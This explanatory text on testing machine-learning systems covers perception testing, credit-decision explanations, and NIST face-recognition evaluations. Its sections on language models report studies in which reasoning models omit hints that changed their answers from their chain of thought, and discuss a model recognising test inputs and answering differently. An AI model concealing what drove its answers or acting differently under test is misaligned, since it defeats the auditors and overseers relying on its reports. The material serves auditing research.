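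Their groups come from an ontology, a structured description of what can occur in the operating conditions. It lists classes such as age, height and weather, the values each can take, and the relations between them. One group might be teenagers between 0.80 and 1.65 metres tall. The tester can write the ontology without knowing anything about the model or its training data, so the test stays independent of the developer's assumptions.

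### Why covering the combinations was not enough

Wiesbrock and Großmann first tried a purely combinatorial test on CenterNet, an object detector trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. They wrote a small ontology with four classes (person, vehicle, outdoor and accessory) and picked photographs to cover every pair of values, then every set of three and every set of four, and drew random samples of the same size for comparison. The stricter the coverage rule, the less the chosen photographs resembled the original collection, and the results did not reproduce the quality the developer had measured.

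The reason is that coverage gives rare situations as much weight as common ones. Suppose a detector has these failure rates:

| Condition | Share of driving | Failure rate | Best split of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1% | 515 |
| Clear night | 25% | 4% | 362 |
| Foggy day | 4% | 10% | 89 |
| Foggy night | 1% | 30% | 34 |

A tester who runs the same number of tests in each condition will measure a failure rate of about 11%. Weighted by how often each condition occurs in use, the failure rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.4%.

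Wiesbrock and Großmann correct for this by assigning a probability to every group. They start with the frequency of each property on its own, such as the share of people in each age band. They then add dependencies between properties. For example, height depends on age, and ignoring this would produce many unrealistic test cases, such as toddlers who are two metres tall.

The testers tried the idea on a network trained with PETA, a collection of pedestrian pictures labelled with attributes such as age and clothing. The developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. The testers got a clearly different figure when they gave every combination of labels equal weight. Matching the frequencies of the individual labels brought their result much closer to the developer's, and modelling the dependencies between labels brought it closer still. Frequencies estimated from web statistics and the testers'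 own experience worked about as well as the true ones.

In this experiment, the testers took their pictures from the model's own training data, so the result does not show how well the model detects new pedestrians. Agreement with the developer is also an odd goal for an independent test, because if the developer's collection contained too few children, a good test should give different results.

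Coverage is still useful despite the CenterNet result. A coverage test can reveal that the detector fails on foggy nights, which a random sample of 100 scenes would probably include only once. A tester can use coverage to look for conditions where the detector is weak, and use probabilities to estimate the overall failure rate.

Someone still has to choose the probabilities, and frequency is not always the right basis. Wiesbrock and Großmann would weight all skin colours equally for ethical reasons, even where one is much more common.

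### Sample sizes for each condition

Once each group has a single failure probability, tests within it behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the tester can calculate how many are needed. A plan that allows no failures does not suit a detector that everyone expects to fail sometimes. Wiesbrock and Großmann instead give an example in which a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. With a 20% risk of each kind of wrong verdict, their plan requires 9,326 tests and allows at most 513 failures.

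The limit of 513 failures is 5.5% of the tests, so a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5.5% will pass about half the time. The chance of rejection reaches 80% only at a true failure rate of about 5.7%. A buyer who wants to reliably reject models that fail 5.5% of the time would need to set the limit below 513.

The larger problem is the number of groups. Applied separately to each of SMIRK's 2,430 combinations, the plan would take about 23 million tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore suggest estimating a single overall rate with stratified sampling, in which the tester samples each group separately and weights its result by how common it is. A pilot run gives a rough failure rate *μ* for each group. The standard rule, called Neyman allocation, then divides the tests in proportion to

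*φ* × √[*μ*(1 − *μ*)]

where *φ* is the group's share of use. (The formula in their paper leaves out the square root.) The last column of the table above follows this rule. Foggy nights get 34 tests out of 1,000 instead of the 10 that their share of driving would give them.

That is efficient for estimating the overall failure rate, but not the rate on foggy nights. Foggy nights had 10 failures in 34 tests, so the 95% interval for their failure rate is about 17% to 46%. A mission owner who cares about foggy nights has to set a separate limit for them, which requires more tests.

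### Testing without correct answers

All these plans need an oracle, a source of the correct answer, for every test. A simulator supplies one, but on a real road someone would have to label each image or lidar scan by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids this labeling by checking a relation between two outputs. The tester runs the model on an input, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, and runs the model again. If the two outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

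Zhou and Sun used this method in 2018 to test Apollo's lidar software. The software uses a map to find the region of interest (the road and junctions where the car can drive) and is supposed to discard everything outside it. Adding stray lidar points outside that region, such as those caused by dust or sensor noise, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If *O* is the set of obstacles detected before the stray points are added and *O′* the set detected after, then *O* ⊆ *O′* should hold.

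Zhou and Sun took frames that Baidu had recorded on real roads, each with more than 100,000 points. For each of three experiments they picked 1,000 frames at random, ran the software, scattered extra points at random outside the region of interest, and ran it again. They then counted the pairs in which the second run found fewer obstacles:

| Points added to each frame | Pairs with fewer obstacles | Failure rate |
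|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding ten points caused the model to stop detecting a pedestrian. Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu, whose engineers confirmed nine days later that it could happen and suggested training the model on altered data.

The test compared only the total number of obstacles, so it would miss an error if a pedestrian vanished and a false obstacle appeared elsewhere. The true failure rates may therefore be higher. On the other hand, some of the obstacles that vanished may have been false ones. The experiment also left out the part of Apollo that tracks objects from frame to frame, which might have compensated for an error in a single frame. For these reasons, the 2.7% is not the chance that the car would have failed to react. It also applies to Apollo software from 2018,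 not the current version.

Metamorphic tests also fail to reveal a pedestrian that the detector misses both before and after the change, because the two results still satisfy the relation. Testing more frames does not fix this. The tests can find faults, but they cannot establish that a detector meets a minimum such as SMIRK's 93%.

### Newer tests of perception

Researchers have since applied the method to more sensors and machines. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of parts of a scene and found that Apollo's camera software detected obstacles inconsistently. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests for cars that share what their sensors detect, and its changes to the scenes include radio interference as well as bad weather. *TigAug* (2025)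 covers traffic lights, and *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) extends the method to robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements.

Much recent work automates writing the relations and making the altered inputs, which people used to do by hand. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules. For example, if a rule requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians, adding a pedestrian to the scene should make the car slower. Testing with a badly derived relation would flag correct driving as a fault, so three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule.

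*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to create test inputs by adding fog, rain, snow or darkness to road scenes, so testers don't have to wait for real bad weather. But the generator can also redraw the road or remove a pedestrian, which changes the correct answer. The researchers reduce this risk by keeping the strength of the alteration at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this also limits how severe the weather in the images can be.

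Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars safety star ratings, also made robustness a core part of its crash-avoidance rating in 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes the aim as rewarding systems that work under realistic variation and not only in ideal test conditions. Euro NCAP's draft protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2024) defines three levels of testing. The standard range contains the most basic and controlled form of each test, the extended range varies only speeds and the point of impact, and the robustness layers add more realistic difficulties.

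Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists these difficulties for frontal collisions: changes in the target's speed and starting position, roadside clutter, obstructed views and glare. In one test, an adult dummy crosses at 8 km/h. Under the July 2026 protocol, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), carmakers first predict how their cars will perform, and a test laboratory then runs tests to verify the predictions. This lets the rating cover more conditions than a laboratory could practically test, provided that carmakers can't guess which predictions it will check.

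### Conditions that nobody listed

All of these tests use changes that someone thought of. Critics object that passing them is weak evidence of robustness to other changes, and the history of pedestrian braking supports this objection. IIHS began with a daylight test, and nearly half of the systems it tested on 2021 models earned the top rating. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that it then found such systems reduced pedestrian crashes by day but not in the dark, and started work on a night test. Its researchers examined reflective clothing later still, and both times cars with such systems were already on the road.

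Manufacturers can also prepare for the conditions on a published list. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP says in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake* that some carmakers had tuned their systems to Euro NCAP's tests and not to real situations. The new robustness conditions are public too, so a carmaker could tune for a dummy at 8 km/h as it did for the old speed. This would be harder if the laboratory picked the speed from a published range on the day of the test.

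One reply to the objection is to restrict the operating conditions. SMIRK does not need a test in snow if it never operates in snow, but then the driver or the car has to detect when conditions change. An early version of SMIRK's safety cage processed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. However, it could not distinguish cones from pedestrians, so the team switched to a version that processes only the area around the detected object.

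The other response is monitoring. A monitor only has to detect that an object is unfamiliar, not identify it. SMIRK's safety cage rejected every cone, sphere, cube and pyramid, although its developers had used only cylinders. But within 80 metres, it removed about 310 false alarms in Infotiv's images and added about 2,760 misses, most of them of the construction worker. It does not operate within 10 metres because it was too unreliable there.

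A monitor is thus another model that needs its own requirements, with separate limits on how often it lets unfamiliar inputs through and how often it blocks ordinary ones. The requirements must also state what happens after it blocks an input. SMIRK then leaves the braking to the driver, which is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but in a driverless car nobody would brake for the construction worker.

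## Testing explanations in credit decisions and language models

When a model refuses someone a loan, the applicant cannot see whether it made a mistake. US law therefore requires lenders to give reasons, which makes credit one of the few fields where explainability is a legal duty. Practitioners surveyed by MLTE's developers rated explainability among the hardest qualities to test.

### What an explainability requirement can demand

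A requirement that a model be "explainable" could mean any of four things:

| Demand | Example for a refused loan | Test from outside |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation exists | Every refusal letter gives reasons | Count the letters without reasons |
| The explanation is faithful | The letter names the factors that drove the refusal | Change those factors and see how far the prediction moves |
| The explanation is stable | The same application always gets the same reasons | Run the explanation tool twice and compare |
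| The explanation helps someone decide | The applicant learns what to change to get a loan | Make the suggested changes in the data and run the model again |

The flower app meets its heat-map requirement if it produces any heat map, so an app that always highlighted the centre of the picture would pass. To test faithfulness, the tester could cover the highlighted area in each photograph and check whether accuracy drops more than when they cover a random patch of the same size.

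A tester can do this with outputs alone, but the developer has to supply the heat maps. Integrated Gradients makes them by adding up the model's gradients at many steps between a blank image and the photograph.

### The lender's duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. A letter that mentions only a low credit score is not enough.

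*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids the lender to leave out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. The lender may choose how to select them. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified.

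The rule requires a faithful explanation but sets no threshold for faithfulness. It doesn't require the lender to advise applicants on how to qualify next time, or even to say in which direction a factor counted. The lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit after the regulatory changes of 2025 and 2026, but they have less official guidance on how to check those reasons. The CFPB reminded lenders in a 2022 circular to validate the accuracy of the tools they use to explain complex models, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with one on the proper use of sample refusal forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

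A larger revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule no longer covers practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons. In October, two organisations sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

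In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its examiners a framework called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models.

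Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of all the data would help an applicant find a wrong entry, but it wouldn't show which of several hundred entries affected the decision.

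### How SHAP and LIME build an explanation

Lenders can't read the reasons for a refusal from a model with hundreds of inputs, so they use tools that estimate how much each input contributed. One such tool, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In a credit model, the "members" are the inputs, also called features, which are separate facts about the applicant.

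Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. An applicant who has missed two payments and uses 90% of her card limit gets a prediction of 22%. The lender compares her with someone who only just qualified, with no missed payments and 30% card use. The tool also runs the model on the two mixtures of these applicants:

| Missed payments | Card use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
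| 0 | 30% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 14% |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 22% |

The effect of the missed payments depends on the order in which the tool makes the changes. They add 6 percentage points if the tool changes them before card use (from 8% to 14%) and 12 if it changes them after (from 10% to 22%). SHAP averages the effects across both orders, which gives 9 points for missed payments and 5 for card use (the average of 2 and 8). The two values add up to 14 points, the difference between the two applicants.

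For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is the average over all *n*! possible orders:

*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*f*(just after changing *i*) − *f*(just before changing *i*)]

Here *f* is the model's prediction. With 20 features, there are about a million combinations. With several hundred, there are too many to try, so the software approximates the result. Some fast versions also use the model's structure, but the basic method needs only inputs and outputs.

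The lender still has to choose which values to report. Suppose a third feature, a long credit history, has a value of −7 because it lowered the applicant's risk to 15%. Ranking by raw values puts missed payments (+9) and card use (+5) at the top. Ranking by absolute size puts credit history second, so the letter would list it as a reason for refusal even though it counted in her favour. She could not tell this from the letter, which need not state whether each feature raised or lowered her risk.

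LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to an applicant's data, runs the model on each variation and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original. Suppose the model predicts a 22% risk for an applicant with two missed payments and 90% card use. The predicted risk is 20% with card use of 80%, 16% with one missed payment and 14% with both changes. The formula then adds 6 percentage points of risk for each missed payment and 2 for every 10 percentage points of card use.

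LIME works only if the model behaves simply near the applicant. If a model adds 8 points to the score of anyone whose card use is above 75%, and all of LIME's variations lie between 80% and 100%, card use will appear to have no effect. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that LIME and SHAP explanations can be made misleading.

### Nine tools and four credit models

Blattner and Stark's study is a collaboration between FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. Its funders include JPMorgan Chase, which is itself a lender. The researchers used credit records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained four models to predict serious payment trouble within two years of opening a card:

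| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who defaults a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The complex models predict better, which gives lenders a reason to use them even though they are harder to explain.

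The researchers picked 3,000 people whose risk XGBoost predicted to be above 10% and treated them as having been refused credit. Five companies' tools and four open-source tools identified the four features that contributed most to each refusal. Four of the nine tools ranked features by raw SHAP values, two ranked them by absolute SHAP values, and three used LIME. The companies are anonymous, so a lender cannot use the study to choose a product.

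### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with almost the same values on the four named features. If the model accepted that neighbour, something other than the named features must have caused the refusal. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk dropped. They repeated both tests with randomly chosen features for comparison.

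| Reasons chosen by | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Refusals overturned, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Refusals overturned, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Faithful reasons should give a low share of accepted neighbours and a high share of overturned refusals. On the complex models, raw SHAP did much better than chance on both measures, while LIME did barely better than chance. Changing the features in LIME's explanations raised the average predicted risk by about one point. On the logistic regression, LIME overturned more refusals than raw SHAP, possibly because LIME's simple formula suits a simple model.

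The table exaggerates the difference between LIME and SHAP, because two of the three LIME tools ranked features by absolute size. For the two SHAP tools that also ranked features this way, about 20% of neighbours were accepted on the complex models, compared with 28% for LIME and 4% for raw SHAP. Much of raw SHAP's advantage may therefore come from the ranking rule, which a lender can change without buying another tool.

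Both tests can give the wrong result. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, but the explanation names debts sent to a collection agency. Nearly everyone with such debts has also missed payments, so the model refuses the neighbours too and the false explanation passes the neighbour test. The perturbation test catches this error, because removing the debts doesn't change the prediction.

But the perturbation test can reject a true reason. If a model relies equally on separate counts of payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, changing one count has little effect, although late payments together caused the refusal. This splitting can also distort the ranking of reasons. If each count has a SHAP value of 4, card use with a value of 5 ranks first, even though the three counts total 12. Blattner and colleagues see potential in explaining groups of related features instead of single ones.

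A lender could require both tests and set a maximum of 5% accepted neighbours. A tool with 120 accepted neighbours out of 3,000, or 4%, would meet this limit even after allowing for chance, since the 95% interval is about 3.4% to 4.8%. The worst raw SHAP tool, at 6%, would fail. The study shows that tools can meet such a limit, but not how much harm an inaccurate reason does, so the lender or regulator would still have to justify the 5% limit.

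The researchers also could not test how lenders translate features into the wording of letters to applicants, because the credit bureau that supplied the data required the names of some features to be hidden. A faithful list of features can still produce a misleading letter if the lender puts them under the wrong heading.

### Agreement between tools

Two tools that faithfully explain the same refusal should give mostly the same reasons. On the logistic regression, pairs of raw SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 of their four features. On the complex models, they shared 1.8, and pairs of LIME tools shared only 0.3.

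Some of this disagreement is superficial, since one tool may list the total card balance and another the change in that balance. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the features into 14 categories, the raw SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of four reasons for the complex models, and the LIME tools on 1.5. But grouping also makes chance agreement more likely. Two tools that picked categories at random would agree on about one of four reasons if all 14 categories were equally common.

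Agreement between tools is not a reliable sign of quality, because bad tools can also agree and the regulation allows different baselines for comparison, which can lead good tools to disagree. The study did not separately measure stability, meaning whether a tool gives the same applicant the same reasons twice. Stability is a particular concern for LIME because it picks its variations at random. The lender can check it by rerunning the tool on a few hundred applications and counting those where any of the four reasons changes.

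The reasons for a refusal also depend on the model. When the raw SHAP tools were applied to the same refusals by XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30% of the features matched. Two lenders with similarly accurate models could therefore send the same person refusal letters that give mostly different reasons but are both accurate.

### Turning reasons into advice

The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year, preferably no more than four. The researchers made these changes in the data and ran the models again. The averages across tools were:

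| Model | Changes per applicant | Refusals overturned | Changes larger than any in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool overturned 98% of XGBoost's refusals, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many to list usefully in a letter. The tool that overturned the fewest refusals, 7%, suggested only four changes per applicant.

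Some applicants may have been so far above the 10% limit that no realistic advice would have helped. The test also assumes that people can change one thing without affecting another. For example, someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan lowers one debt and raises another, so the real improvement may be smaller than the model predicts.

For the complex models, a company's advice and its reasons for refusal typically had only one feature in common, and for more than a third of applicants they had none. A past bankruptcy may be the true reason for a refusal, but the applicant can't undo it. A regulator who wants letters to contain useful advice should therefore require it separately from the reasons.

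Explanations were also a poor guide for lenders who wanted to change the model itself. In the companion paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), some companies suggested dropping the features that contributed most to differences between racial groups. Dropping them made the models' predictions worse without making the models significantly fairer. Automated searches for fairer models worked better.

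### Reasons that a language model writes itself

A credit model has a fixed list of features that a tester can change one at a time, whereas a language model accepts any text as input and can write out its own reasons. Many current language models produce a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines such a text as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

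The AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models each multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and a note that contained the answer and appeared to come from unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

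When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For hints about unauthorised access, Claude did so in 41% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 19%. A person who read only the stated reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. A lender whose refusal letters omitted a principal reason this often would violate Regulation B.

The experiment is a black-box test, and a tester could adapt it to a model that screens loan applications. The tester would add an irrelevant fact, such as the name of the applicant's employer, and count only the cases where the decision changes. If 200 decisions out of 2,000 change and the model mentions the employer in 50 of them, the mention rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 31%. Some decisions may change by chance, so the tester should run the unaltered applications twice to see how often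 that happens.

The result gives a reason to distrust a model's explanation, but a high score would not prove that the explanation is complete, because a model could mention every planted hint and still omit an influence that the testers had not planted. The models also did not need to write out their reasoning on these questions, since they could use a hint without working through any steps. A chain of thought may be more informative on a task that is too hard to solve without one.

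*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tests for unfaithfulness without planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. For example, if a model answers "yes" both to whether film A came out before film B and to whether B came out before A, at least one answer must be wrong. Comparing the two answers is a metamorphic test, like the one for Apollo's lidar software. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

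*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and form of the reasoning, which suggests that one score cannot describe a model in all uses. One earlier comparison found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Another found that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors, which makes its reasoning hard to monitor. Anthropic's percentages for two models from early 2025 are therefore not a good estimate for current models, so a buyer would have to test a current model on the intended task.

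The requirement must also specify which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking text differs from the final answer in models with downloadable weights. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* suggests that the thinking text may be the more faithful of the two. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the thinking text, or none of it. If a bank's staff see only the final answer, the tester should measure whether that answer mentions the hint.

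Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), argue that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. Outputs alone can show that an explanation is incomplete, because a hint may change the answer without being mentioned. But if the explanation does mention the hint, outputs alone cannot confirm that the model used it as described.

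### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies a similar argument to audits in general. Auditors who see only outputs learn how a model handles the inputs they tried, but have little basis for predicting its behaviour on others. They can't study its parts separately, and when they find a fault, they often can't tell the developer what caused it. The paper also describes black-box explanation methods as unreliable. LIME's results on the complex credit models fit that description better than raw SHAP's do.

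Black-box results can also mislead because a model may behave differently when tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could likewise learn to recognise questions that look like a test and answer them differently. Running more questions of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Random tests also cannot rule out a failure that occurs only when an input contains a particular rare phrase.

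Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access, so they can use gradients to search for the worst inputs, examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it to see whether harmful abilities reappear. They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For a credit model, such information could show that a group of applicants was missing from the training data, which might be hard to discover from the outputs.

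The main reply is that models affect people through their outputs. A credit applicant gets a decision and a letter, whatever the model's weights are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the particular system being audited. Auditors can query a model repeatedly with little effort. They can also use the same test on any supplier's product, just as the credit study used the same test on logistic regression and neural networks.

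The paper overstates the reliability of black-box results by calling them "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. They are faithful only if the supplier deploys the version the auditor tested and the model responds to test inputs as it does to any others. Auditors can make both assumptions safer by mixing test cases into ordinary traffic and repeating the tests after every update, but they cannot remove the risk that a model detects the test cases and responds to them differently.

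Deeper access also has drawbacks. Every outsider who holds a copy of the weights makes theft more likely. Casper and colleagues respond that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit this risk. For example, auditors could work on the developer's premises, or use an interface that returns gradients without exposing the weights. These arrangements take time and money, and auditors need more skill to use them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that some audits may need stronger access but leaves open which ones.

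The benefit of white-box access depends partly on the model. The credit study's logistic regression has 44 features, and a tester who can read their coefficients can calculate each feature's contribution directly. The larger neural network's weights do not show these contributions directly, so the tester would still need a tool like SHAP to explain a refusal. White-box access to that network would help more with other tasks, such as finding the smallest change to an application that reverses the decision.

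The lender is best placed to run the tests of faithfulness and stability, because it has the applications and can query the model thousands of times, while an applicant sees only one decision. If the lender built the model, its testers should also use the model's internals. A lender that rents the model may have only black-box access unless the contract provides for more. An independent auditor could then repeat the tests with applications the vendor has never seen. The auditor should report what access it had so that readers can judge which faults the audit could have missed.

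## Face recognition tests run by a government laboratory

Face recognition developers can send their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which runs it on photographs that the developers never see. By contrast, MLPerf entrants test their own systems, and IDx paid for the trial of its own product. NIST began the current series in 2017 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and has since split it into two evaluations. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests whether software can establish who someone is, and the second covers other kinds of face analysis.

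### A sealed program with a fixed interface

A developer submits a compiled library, which is code that computers can run but people cannot easily read. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the functions it must contain. One function turns a photograph into a template, a block of data that represents the face. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer decides everything else, including the format of the template. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* does not describe how the submissions work because they are "compiled black-box libraries".

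If the software finds no face in a photograph, it must still return a template, even if it is empty, and NIST still runs the comparison. A developer therefore can't raise its score by skipping difficult photographs. The main analysis of the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, left out patients whose pictures the software could not read.

NIST first checks that a developer's library gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's own. It then times the software and runs the full evaluation if the software is fast enough. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that the software may not learn from the test images, because customers normally use such products as shipped. The software may not contact a server either. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

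NIST limits the median time on a single processor core to 1.5 seconds for making a template and 0.1 milliseconds for comparing two. It uses medians because, according to Grother and colleagues, it "cannot regulate the maximum value". A program that took 1.4 seconds to make a template for 51% of photographs and a minute for the rest would therefore meet the template limit.

NIST can run very large tests because each comparison is fast. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials, and NIST can get that many from a small collection by pairing every photograph with every other. Photographs of 2,500 different people make over three million pairs, and comparing them all at the limit of 0.1 milliseconds per pair takes about five minutes. Pairs that share a photograph are not independent, so the test needs more photographs than this, but NIST's mugshot and border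 collections each cover more than a million people.

Sequestered data lose some of their value each time the tester reuses them. Developers never see NIST's images, but after each submission they learn whether their latest changes improved the score. NIST currently makes developers wait three months between submissions, partly to slow this kind of tuning. The vendor Neurotechnology has sent NIST 22 libraries, numbered 000 to 021.

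### False matches and false non-matches

One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, for example whether a traveller is the person in the passport. One-to-many matching searches a gallery of stored faces for someone whose identity is unknown. In both, the software reports a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. In one-to-one matching, it can make two kinds of error:

- The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that score at or above the threshold.
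- The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A false non-match rate is meaningless on its own, since a program that accepted everyone would have a rate of zero. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and then compares their false non-match rates. Using the same threshold for every algorithm would not work, because their scores have different scales. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and none of them are probabilities.

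One-to-many matching is harder because every face in the gallery is another chance for a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not in a gallery of *N* faces is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^*N*

If the false match rate is one in a million, a search of a gallery of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong person. A search of a gallery of 12 million would return about 12 wrong people on average. NIST therefore measures the errors of whole searches. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person.

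Good algorithms can handle galleries of millions of photos. In 2023, IDEMIA's algorithm was right 99.88% of the time with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced another top result in the one-to-many test.

### Results on easy and hard photographs

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026. NIST's table lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers, including Neurotechnology.

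| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
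| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

An officer takes the border photos with a webcam, while the kiosk takes its photos automatically. Many kiosk photos show a face tilted downwards or partly cut off, and some have other faces in the background. Even the best algorithm fails about 24 times as often on kiosk photos as on the visa and border photos, although the false match rate allowed for kiosk photos is ten times higher. Twelve years of ageing makes no difference to the best algorithm. The gap between the best and the median algorithm, in percentage points, is widest on difficult photos, so a buyer with good cameras has less to gain from choosing the top product.

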